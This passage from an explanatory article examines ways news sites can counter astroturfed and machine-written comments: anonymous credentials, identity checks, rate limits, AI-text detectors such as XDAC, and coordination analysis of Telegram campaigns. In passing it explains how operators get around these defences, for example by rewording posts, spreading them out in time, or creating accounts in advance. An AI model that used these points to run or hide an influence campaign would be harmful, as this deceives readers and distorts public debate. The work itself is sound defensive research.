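If the issuer audits one check in 128, a verifier that invents 500 people has about a 2% chance of getting away with it.

The audits are useless if the issuer is part of the fraud. An extended version of TrollThrottle therefore publishes how many people each verifier has approved. A small newspaper that claimed a million subscribers would attract suspicion, but 500 extra names on a large newspaper's list probably would not, so readers still have to trust whoever checks identities.

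### Proof of personhood in 2026

Proof-of-personhood systems let people show that they are human and, ideally, that they have registered only once. The best-known one in use is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that nobody with the same irises has registered before. The person can then prove to a website that they are a unique human without giving their name. As in TrollThrottle, the website receives a code that lets it recognise repeat use but doesn't identify the user.

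World ID requires an eye scan rather than a passport, which many people lack. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop collecting eye scans there, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. The company says it doesn't keep the photographs. People may still be reluctant to have their eyes scanned to comment on an article about a new road.

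A 2024 European Union regulation gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer residents a digital identity wallet, an app that builds on government documents and can prove facts about its owner. The regulation also allows pseudonyms where the law doesn't require a person's real identity. A newspaper could use such a wallet to confirm that a commenter is a real person, but to enforce one comment limit across many sites it would also need something like TrollThrottle's codes.

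Naver's identity check and China's real-name rules are older and simpler than TrollThrottle. They connect each account to a known person, which makes it harder to invent people. However, they give the site or its verification partner information that TrollThrottle would keep from them. They also don't prevent people from selling their accounts, as the Shanxi group's purchases show.

Even a perfect scan or passport check can't show who is using the credential a month later. A site could require a new scan before every comment, but few readers would put up with that, and a paid helper could still provide the scan.

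### Bursts of comments under one article

Most of these limits would not have stopped the 190-plus identical comments posted on Tagesschau's page in one minute. Each account posted just once, so even a limit of one comment per account would not have blocked any of them.

TrollThrottle in its basic form would also have been weak here. It lets people use a new nickname for every comment, so with a limit of 20 a day, ten people could have posted all 190. Esiyok and colleagues suggest in passing that the software could add a second code that depends on the discussion instead of the slot, so that each person has only one identity in any discussion. Readers would then see that ten people had written the 190 comments. An operator could no longer use one credential to stage a conversation, and would need 190 identities to look like 190 people.

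A site could also limit how quickly comments appear on an article. At ten a minute, the 190 comments would take at least 19 minutes to appear, giving a moderator some time to notice them. But honest readers who tried to comment during those minutes would also have to wait. On a busy page, the delay would be impractically long. The ABS-CBN post that "High Five" targeted received about 23,000 comments, which would have taken more than 38 hours to appear at that rate.

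Someone running a commenting program could use such a limit to silence people. If a site accepts ten comments a minute and rejects the rest, the program can keep everyone else out by submitting ten at the start of each minute. The site should therefore delay the extra comments instead of rejecting them.

A news site could also delay only comments from new accounts. The accounts that Wackenreuther and colleagues found behind the Tagesschau burst were new, so this rule would have delayed their comments without affecting regular readers. It would inconvenience a real reader who has just registered to correct a mistake in the article. An operator could get around the rule by creating accounts months in advance, but would have to store them and hope that the site didn't remove them.

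The Asia Business Daily's *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments* describes Naver's newest measure, a plan to close the comments under an article when AI detects too many malicious ones. This would stop a flood of abuse, but it would also let people who dislike a discussion end it by posting enough abuse themselves.

Any speed limit has less effect on an operator who is willing to wait. An operator could still post 190 comments in a day by posting one about every seven and a half minutes, and someone who read the article the next morning would see the same comments as without the limit. The limit is most useful in the first hour, when early comments can set the tone for later ones and moderators are still catching up.

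### Who loses from the limits

Limits also affect people who simply like commenting. In the data Kim and Noh studied, the most active 10% of commenters wrote about half of all comments, and the imbalance was greatest for politics. A strict cap would block many real comments about politics, where a newspaper may particularly want a lively discussion.

Some people comment so often that they look like bots. Esiyok and colleagues describe a cricket fan who averaged 96 comments a day on Reddit and posted 928 during one World Cup match between India and Afghanistan. They also cite the journalist Michael Kreil, who contacted supposed political bots and found that many were real people who posted well over 150 messages a day. A daily limit cannot distinguish such people from an operator's accounts.

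Esiyok and colleagues reply that a limit may improve the discussion by encouraging people to think before they post. The Naver data give this argument some support. A computer classifier rated 15% of comments by the most active 1% as hateful, compared with 6% among the least active 40%. But Kim and Noh also found that month-to-month changes in hostility came almost entirely from how people in each group behaved, rather than from how much each group posted. A limit might therefore reduce the total amount of abuse without making anyone calmer.

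A limit of three comments per article can also end a useful exchange. A nurse answering readers' questions about a hospital story, for example, would soon reach it. Naver's separate allowance for replies partly solves this, and a newspaper could let moderators raise the limit for someone who is plainly helping.

Privacy is a more serious objection. People may not want their employer, family or government to know what they think, and a site that collects identities can leak them. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The following year the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement because it violated freedom of speech.

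TrollThrottle answers much of this objection well. The newspaper never learns a commenter's name, and the verifier doesn't see her comments. A thief who stole the verifier's records could learn from them that she had registered, but not what she had written. But the system doesn't hide her internet address, so a newspaper or government that can trace her connection may still identify her. Commenters who need strong protection would also have to use an anonymity service such as Tor.

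Ordinary readers may not understand or trust the cryptography, and some would keep quiet if a newspaper asked for their passport before letting them criticise the government. Even a milder loss of privacy can have this effect. *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* found that when a website made users' past comments public, malicious comments fell, but so did comments of every other kind. The effect was stronger among older women.

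Identity checks also exclude people. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others, such as refugees, may have one that a verifier doesn't accept. Esiyok and colleagues would let readers choose between several kinds of check, so that somebody without a passport could qualify through a newspaper subscription. This helps, but a subscription costs money, and each additional method gives people another chance to register twice. Verifiers could compare their lists in encrypted form and cancel duplicate registrations, if the lists contain matching details for the same person.

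A newspaper could still publish comments from people who fail or refuse a verification check, but allow them fewer comments and use only verified people's votes to rank the discussion. It could also show the number of verified commenters next to the total number of comments. This would let an undocumented migrant describe what had happened to her without letting an operator with two hundred unverified accounts add to the verified count.

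## Recognising machine-written and coordinated comments

A publisher that could recognise fake comments could remove them without knowing who wrote them or limiting what its readers discuss. Wang and colleagues defended their research partly by arguing that it would help publishers recognise such comments, and cited a 2019 finding that the best defence against machine-written fake news is a strong generator of it.

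### Using a generator to build a detector

Rowan Zellers and colleagues built a language model called Grover that could write fake news articles, then trained several programs to tell its articles from real ones. A detector built from Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other programs. A language model leaves faint statistical traces in its choice of words, and a detector built the same way picks them up most easily.

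However, the detector did little better than guessing when it had only a few articles by the largest version of Grover to learn from. Adding articles by a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%. Training on one model's articles therefore partly helped it recognise those of a closely related model, but articles by another company's model would probably have been harder to recognise.

Detectors do need examples of machine-written text, but researchers no longer have much reason to build new comment generators to get them, because general language models can supply as many as anyone wants. A detector trained on the 2021 program's output would have learned to recognise remarks like "It is nice", which would hardly help it recognise a made-up opinion on fuel tax attributed to a retired refinery worker.

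### Whether readers can tell

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted them to the government consultation through its official website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 responses, and later withdrew them. When he asked people to sort a sample of machine-written and real submissions, they did no better than guessing.

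People do only slightly better with today's short political posts. According to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), 1,122 participants tried to tell real posts about a 2024 US presidential debate from machine-written ones. They correctly identified the machine-written posts in 58.6% of comparisons, doing better with posts from TikTok and worse with those from X. They also tended to assume that negative posts came from people and positive ones from AI. This tendency likely makes machine-written attacks harder to recognise, which matters because many political campaigns consist mainly of attacks.

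The closest test on news comments is small. For *XDAC* (2025), Go, Kim and colleagues had four people rate 210 Korean comments, each shown with its article. The raters judged 67.1% of the machine-written comments and 72.9% of the human ones to be human-written. They correctly identified only 19.3% of the machine-written comments, and wrongly judged 10.5% of the human ones to be machine-written. They were unsure about the rest.

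The raters also judged 71.3% of the machine-written comments to be grammatical and natural, compared with 44.6% of the human ones. Readers who treat clumsy writing as a sign of machine authorship will therefore tend to suspect human commenters.

Software can find differences that readers miss. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared posts by nine open-weight models with real posts from three social media platforms. Automated analysis could distinguish even the most advanced of these models from human users, whichever methods the researchers used to make the text more realistic.

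### How text detectors work

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is. It runs the text through a language model, which estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. The detector then calculates

s = −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where n is the number of words and wᵢ is the i-th word. A low s means that the model would have expected most of the words. Machine-written text tends to score lower than human text because language models favour probable words.

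The score is an average, so it becomes more reliable as the text gets longer. If the words vary roughly independently, the random error in s is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a comment of 11 words, the average length in the Korean data, has about six times as much random error as a 400-word essay. A single slang word or politician's name can change a short comment's score by more than the difference between human and machine writing.

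Another kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and machine-written text. It can learn any feature that separates the two, including punctuation and common phrases, which makes it more accurate on familiar material. But some of those features may have little to do with who wrote the text. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, found this problem in an earlier Korean test collection, on which a simple program based only on comma use did deceptively well.

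A publisher can also ask a general language model whether a machine wrote a comment. Go and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Without examples, it recognised only 23.4% of the machine-written comments. Showing it 100 examples raised the share to 51.5%.

Detectors made for longer texts also did poorly. GPTZero, a commercial service, normally requires at least 250 characters, while the Korean comments averaged 51. Go and colleagues used a version without the minimum, and its F1 score was only 41.7%, where 100% is perfect. The best of the 12 methods based on word statistics scored 77.2%.

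### XDAC

Go and colleagues then built XDAC, a detector designed for short Korean news comments. They collected 1.3 million human comments from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so very few could have come from a language model. They had 14 models write another million, varying the sentiment of the comments and the material the models worked from. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Naver.

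To find out what distinguished machine-written comments from human ones, the researchers trained preliminary classifiers and examined which parts of each comment most influenced the result. The machine-written comments relied on standard phrases such as "it seems". People repeated characters for emphasis or laughter, and their spacing was less tidy. About 52% of the human comments contained a repeated character, compared with 12% of the machine-written ones. Line breaks appeared in about 10% of the human comments and almost none of the machine-written ones.

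Ordinary language-processing software discards much of this information before it reaches the classifier. XDAC keeps it by recording, for example, that a laughing character appeared five times in a row. The full system had an F1 score of 98.5%, compared with 95.3% for a similar classifier without XDAC's additions.

XDAC detected 99.3% of the machine-written comments in the test and correctly passed 97.4% of the human ones. For comments of fewer than six words, its F1 score fell to 94.1%. It could check more than 400 comments a second.

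These results show that a detector can identify short machine-written comments if it has been trained on plenty of similar ones. They don't show how well XDAC would detect comments from a new model, because the test comments came from the same 14 models as the training comments. Some of its success may come from differences in tone. In the sample that the human raters judged, 48.2% of the machine-written comments were positive, compared with 10% of the human ones, and an operator attacking a politician would not produce so many positive comments.

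Kim and Lee later tested XDAC on Korean essays, research abstracts and newspaper editorials. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. XDAC scored 0.65 on texts a model had written from scratch. When set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of human texts, it caught none of the machine-written ones.

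This is a severe drop, but unfamiliar models may not be the main cause. Three of the five models in the new test were missing from XDAC's training data, but the texts were also much more formal than news comments. Student essays contain little typed laughter, whether a person or a model wrote them. The test shows that XDAC's accuracy doesn't carry over to new material as a whole. A publisher would still need to test it on news comments by new models, and to repeat that test as operators changed models.

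Kim and Lee's own detector did better, with an AUROC of 0.88 on the same texts. But it was trained on the same three kinds of writing, and it did much worse on human texts that a model had only revised. This matters for comment sections because many people may use a chatbot to correct or translate their own opinions.

XDAC can also predict which family of models wrote a comment, with an F1 score of 84.3%. An investigator could use this to decide which provider to ask for records, though there may be no provider to ask if the likely family is open-weight.

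### False alarms

A detector's flags, like a toxicity filter's, are less reliable when the comments it targets are rare. Suppose a newspaper receives 12,000 comments a day, 600 of them machine-written. Its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the human comments.

| | Comments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Human | 11,400 | 228 | 11,172 |
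| Total | 12,000 | 768 | 11,232 |

About 30% of the flagged comments (228 of 768) come from people. In general, if a share p of all comments is machine-written, the detector catches a share d of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of human comments, then the share of flagged comments that are human is

(1 − p) · f / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

The result depends heavily on p. If only 60 of the 12,000 comments are machine-written, the same detector flags 54 of them and 239 human ones, so about 82% of its flags are wrong. XDAC's better detection rate wouldn't help much. With its test figures and 600 machine-written comments, a third of its flags would still be wrong.

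A moderator can read a comment flagged as toxic and see whether it is abusive, but usually can't tell by reading whether a comment flagged as machine-written really is. The newspaper would need other evidence, such as the account's history, before deleting it.

False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common machine-written comments are. Go and colleagues ran XDAC on 5.24 million comments posted on Naver between January 2023 and August 2024. It flagged 108,132 of them, or 2.1%. But in the earlier test, it had wrongly flagged 2.6% of human comments. At that rate, it would have flagged about 136,000 comments even if people had written all of them.

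The researchers describe the highest-scoring quarter of flagged comments (27,029) as likely to be machine-written. Some may well be, especially where one account had many flagged comments, but the total doesn't establish that they are. Naver acknowledged that the findings were important.

A later Korean study, *대규모 언어모델(LLM) 기반 AI 댓글 탐지*, reports a detector with more than 99% accuracy. It classified between 1.46% and 3.80% of comments on South Korea's 2025 presidential election as machine-written. The study treats this range as a minimum and as a sign of artificial interference, but the range could just as easily be too high. An error rate close to 1% for human comments would account for most of the lower figure, and the human comments used in training came from the 2022 election, which had different candidates and events. Even a correct flag wouldn't prove interference, since a voter can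 ask a chatbot for help writing a comment.

### Looking for patterns across many comments

A detector can be wrong about many individual comments and still reveal a campaign. Suppose people post 500 comments in an hour on a newspaper's site. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate will flag about ten of them, and usually between four and sixteen. If an operator adds 50 machine-written comments in that hour, the detector will flag about 45 of those too. The newspaper can't be certain about any one of the 55 flagged comments, but it can be fairly sure that something unusual happened.

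*Lost in Transformation*, a 2023 study of campaign detection, found that its classifiers, though not very reliable, could in practice reveal campaigns that spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (PLOS ONE, 25 November), used a GPT model to write messages and mixed them into real streams of social media posts. He compared several detectors, and the one that worked best was based on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. Grouping its results by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns of small artificial campaigns.

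Grouping comments by user can be very informative. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of human comments at random, the chance that it flags five or more of one person's 20 comments is about 1 in 26,000. But its mistakes are not random, because somebody who writes formally or always uses a translation program may trigger it repeatedly. Moderators should therefore review an account with many flagged comments rather than suspend it automatically.

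Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. These findings are harder to judge because nobody has a list of which election posts were artificial, whereas he knew which messages were artificial in the controlled experiments. More people were also using chatbots by then, so some of the increase may come from ordinary users.

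### Recognising coordination without judging the text

Investigators can also ignore who or what wrote the comments and look for accounts that behave alike. Four kinds of evidence are particularly useful:

- **Timing:** the accounts repeatedly post within seconds or minutes of one another.
- **Wording:** they use the same sentences, links or unusual spelling mistakes.
- **Creation dates:** many of them opened on the same day.
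- **Targets:** they keep commenting under the same articles, out of thousands they could have chosen.

The European broadcasters found several of these signs in the copied comments of 2026. Checking for them does not require a text detector, and a campaign with human writers can show all four.

*Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that tries to identify accounts run by state-sponsored trolls from the sequence of their sharing activity and the reactions they receive. It uses none of the text, so better writing doesn't help hide these accounts. But the method needs a history of activity, and an account that has posted only one comment has little.

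Coordination is also hard for an operator to avoid. Schoch and colleagues found very similar patterns in astroturfing campaigns across several continents. They suggest that hired commenters don't care about the cause as real supporters do, so they put little effort into making each account distinctive.

That explanation is weaker for a campaign run by software. A language model doesn't get bored, and it can give the two-hundredth account its own voice as easily as the first. But the accounts still serve the same purpose, and somebody still has to decide what they promote and when.

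### The Telegram experiment

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts in real data belong to a campaign, so they can't easily measure how many a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, got around this by adding invented campaigns to 1.07 million real messages they collected from 195 public Telegram channels, most of them news and commentary channels that covered the wars in the Middle East in 2025. Each campaign was a group of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels, which they added to the data without posting anything on Telegram.

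Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts promoting a fictional claim. In some campaigns all the channels copied the same text, while in others a language model reworded it for each channel or translated it into another language.

The detectors compared every pair of channels. For channels i and j, they counted the pairs of matching posts, cᵢⱼ, and corrected for how much each channel published:

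wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / √(nᵢ · nⱼ)

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. Suppose two news channels with 1,000 posts each have 40 matching pairs, because they report the same events. Their score is 40/1,000, or 0.04. Two fake channels with 50 posts each and 20 matching pairs score 20/50, or 0.4. Without the correction, the large news channels would have looked more suspicious. Each channel's final score was the sum of its five strongest ties.

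The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors, which differed in what they counted as a match.

| What counts as a match | Favourable case | AUROC | Difficult case | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copy one text | 1.00 | Each channel has its own wording | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes, more often than chance predicts | Channels post within five minutes of one another | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
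| Similar words within six hours | Reworded claims about a named organisation | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Rewording defeated the search for identical text, but the timing detector does not depend on wording, so a campaign whose channels all posted at once remained easy to find even if no two posts were the same. The timing detector failed only when the posts were spread out. Comparing the posts' meaning could still reveal the campaign then, even if half the channels wrote in English and half in Russian. A publisher that relies on one signal is therefore much easier to fool than one that combines several.

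The quiet campaigns were hard to catch in practice, even though the detector's scores on them looked good. An AUROC of 0.87 means that most fake channels ranked above most real ones, but a moderator only has time to examine the top of the list. On average, the ten most suspicious channels included one fake channel or fewer. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones, so a moderator would have to investigate roughly 30 innocent channels to find eight fake ones.

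These errors fell unevenly across political groups. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 16% of the pro-Russian ones, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which looked for similar words, wrongly flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their exact percentages mean little. But a detector can wrongly flag one political side more often than another without anyone intending it.

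News comments would probably be harder to sort than Telegram channels. People commenting on the same article discuss the same thing, so many sincere comments about petrol prices will be similar in meaning. A publisher would learn more by comparing accounts across many articles. Comment accounts also tend to have fewer posts to compare than a busy news channel. But the publisher can see account creation dates and login records, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't have.

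In another part of the study, the researchers replaced 100 of the real channels with simulated ones written by a language model. Every detector then failed. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so a campaign no longer stood out. Real comment sections are much less uniform, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that they could become more alike as ordinary people write with AI.

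### Organised supporters

The hardest cases for coordination detectors are real people who act together. Suppose a trade union emails its members about a pension reform and asks them to comment on a newspaper's report. That evening, 200 of them do. Many have only just registered because they have never commented before. They make the same three points, and some paste a sentence from the email. Their timing, wording, account creation dates and targets look much like those of 200 sock puppets.

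People can also behave alike without an organiser. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out that viral trends and popular hashtags produce similar patterns. They distinguish coordinated behaviour, which anyone with the data can measure, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts are central.

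One dataset used by Di Marco and colleagues contains 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. They label accounts as coordinated if the similarity scores linking them are in the top 1%. Some accounts will always meet this threshold, even in an election without manipulation. They therefore say only that the accounts were coordinated, since the data can't show whether the accounts were authentic.

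In the Telegram experiment, some of the simulated channels repeated a campaign's claims after seeing them, and detectors then flagged several of these channels as part of the campaign. Detectors could likewise flag real readers who believe a fake comment and repeat it.

Evidence about the accounts is more useful here than further analysis of the comments. Two hundred union members normally have separate devices, passwords and internet connections, while an operator's accounts may share some of these. An identity check could also show, without revealing names, that 200 different people are behind the accounts. Platforms and publishers hold most of this information and outside researchers seldom see it, which is one reason researchers often can't tell whether a network is fake.

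A publisher that lacks such evidence can still tell readers what it does know. A notice saying that 200 accounts, most of them new, posted similar comments within an hour would be accurate in either case. It would help readers who were treating the comments as a poll, without accusing the union's members of being bots.
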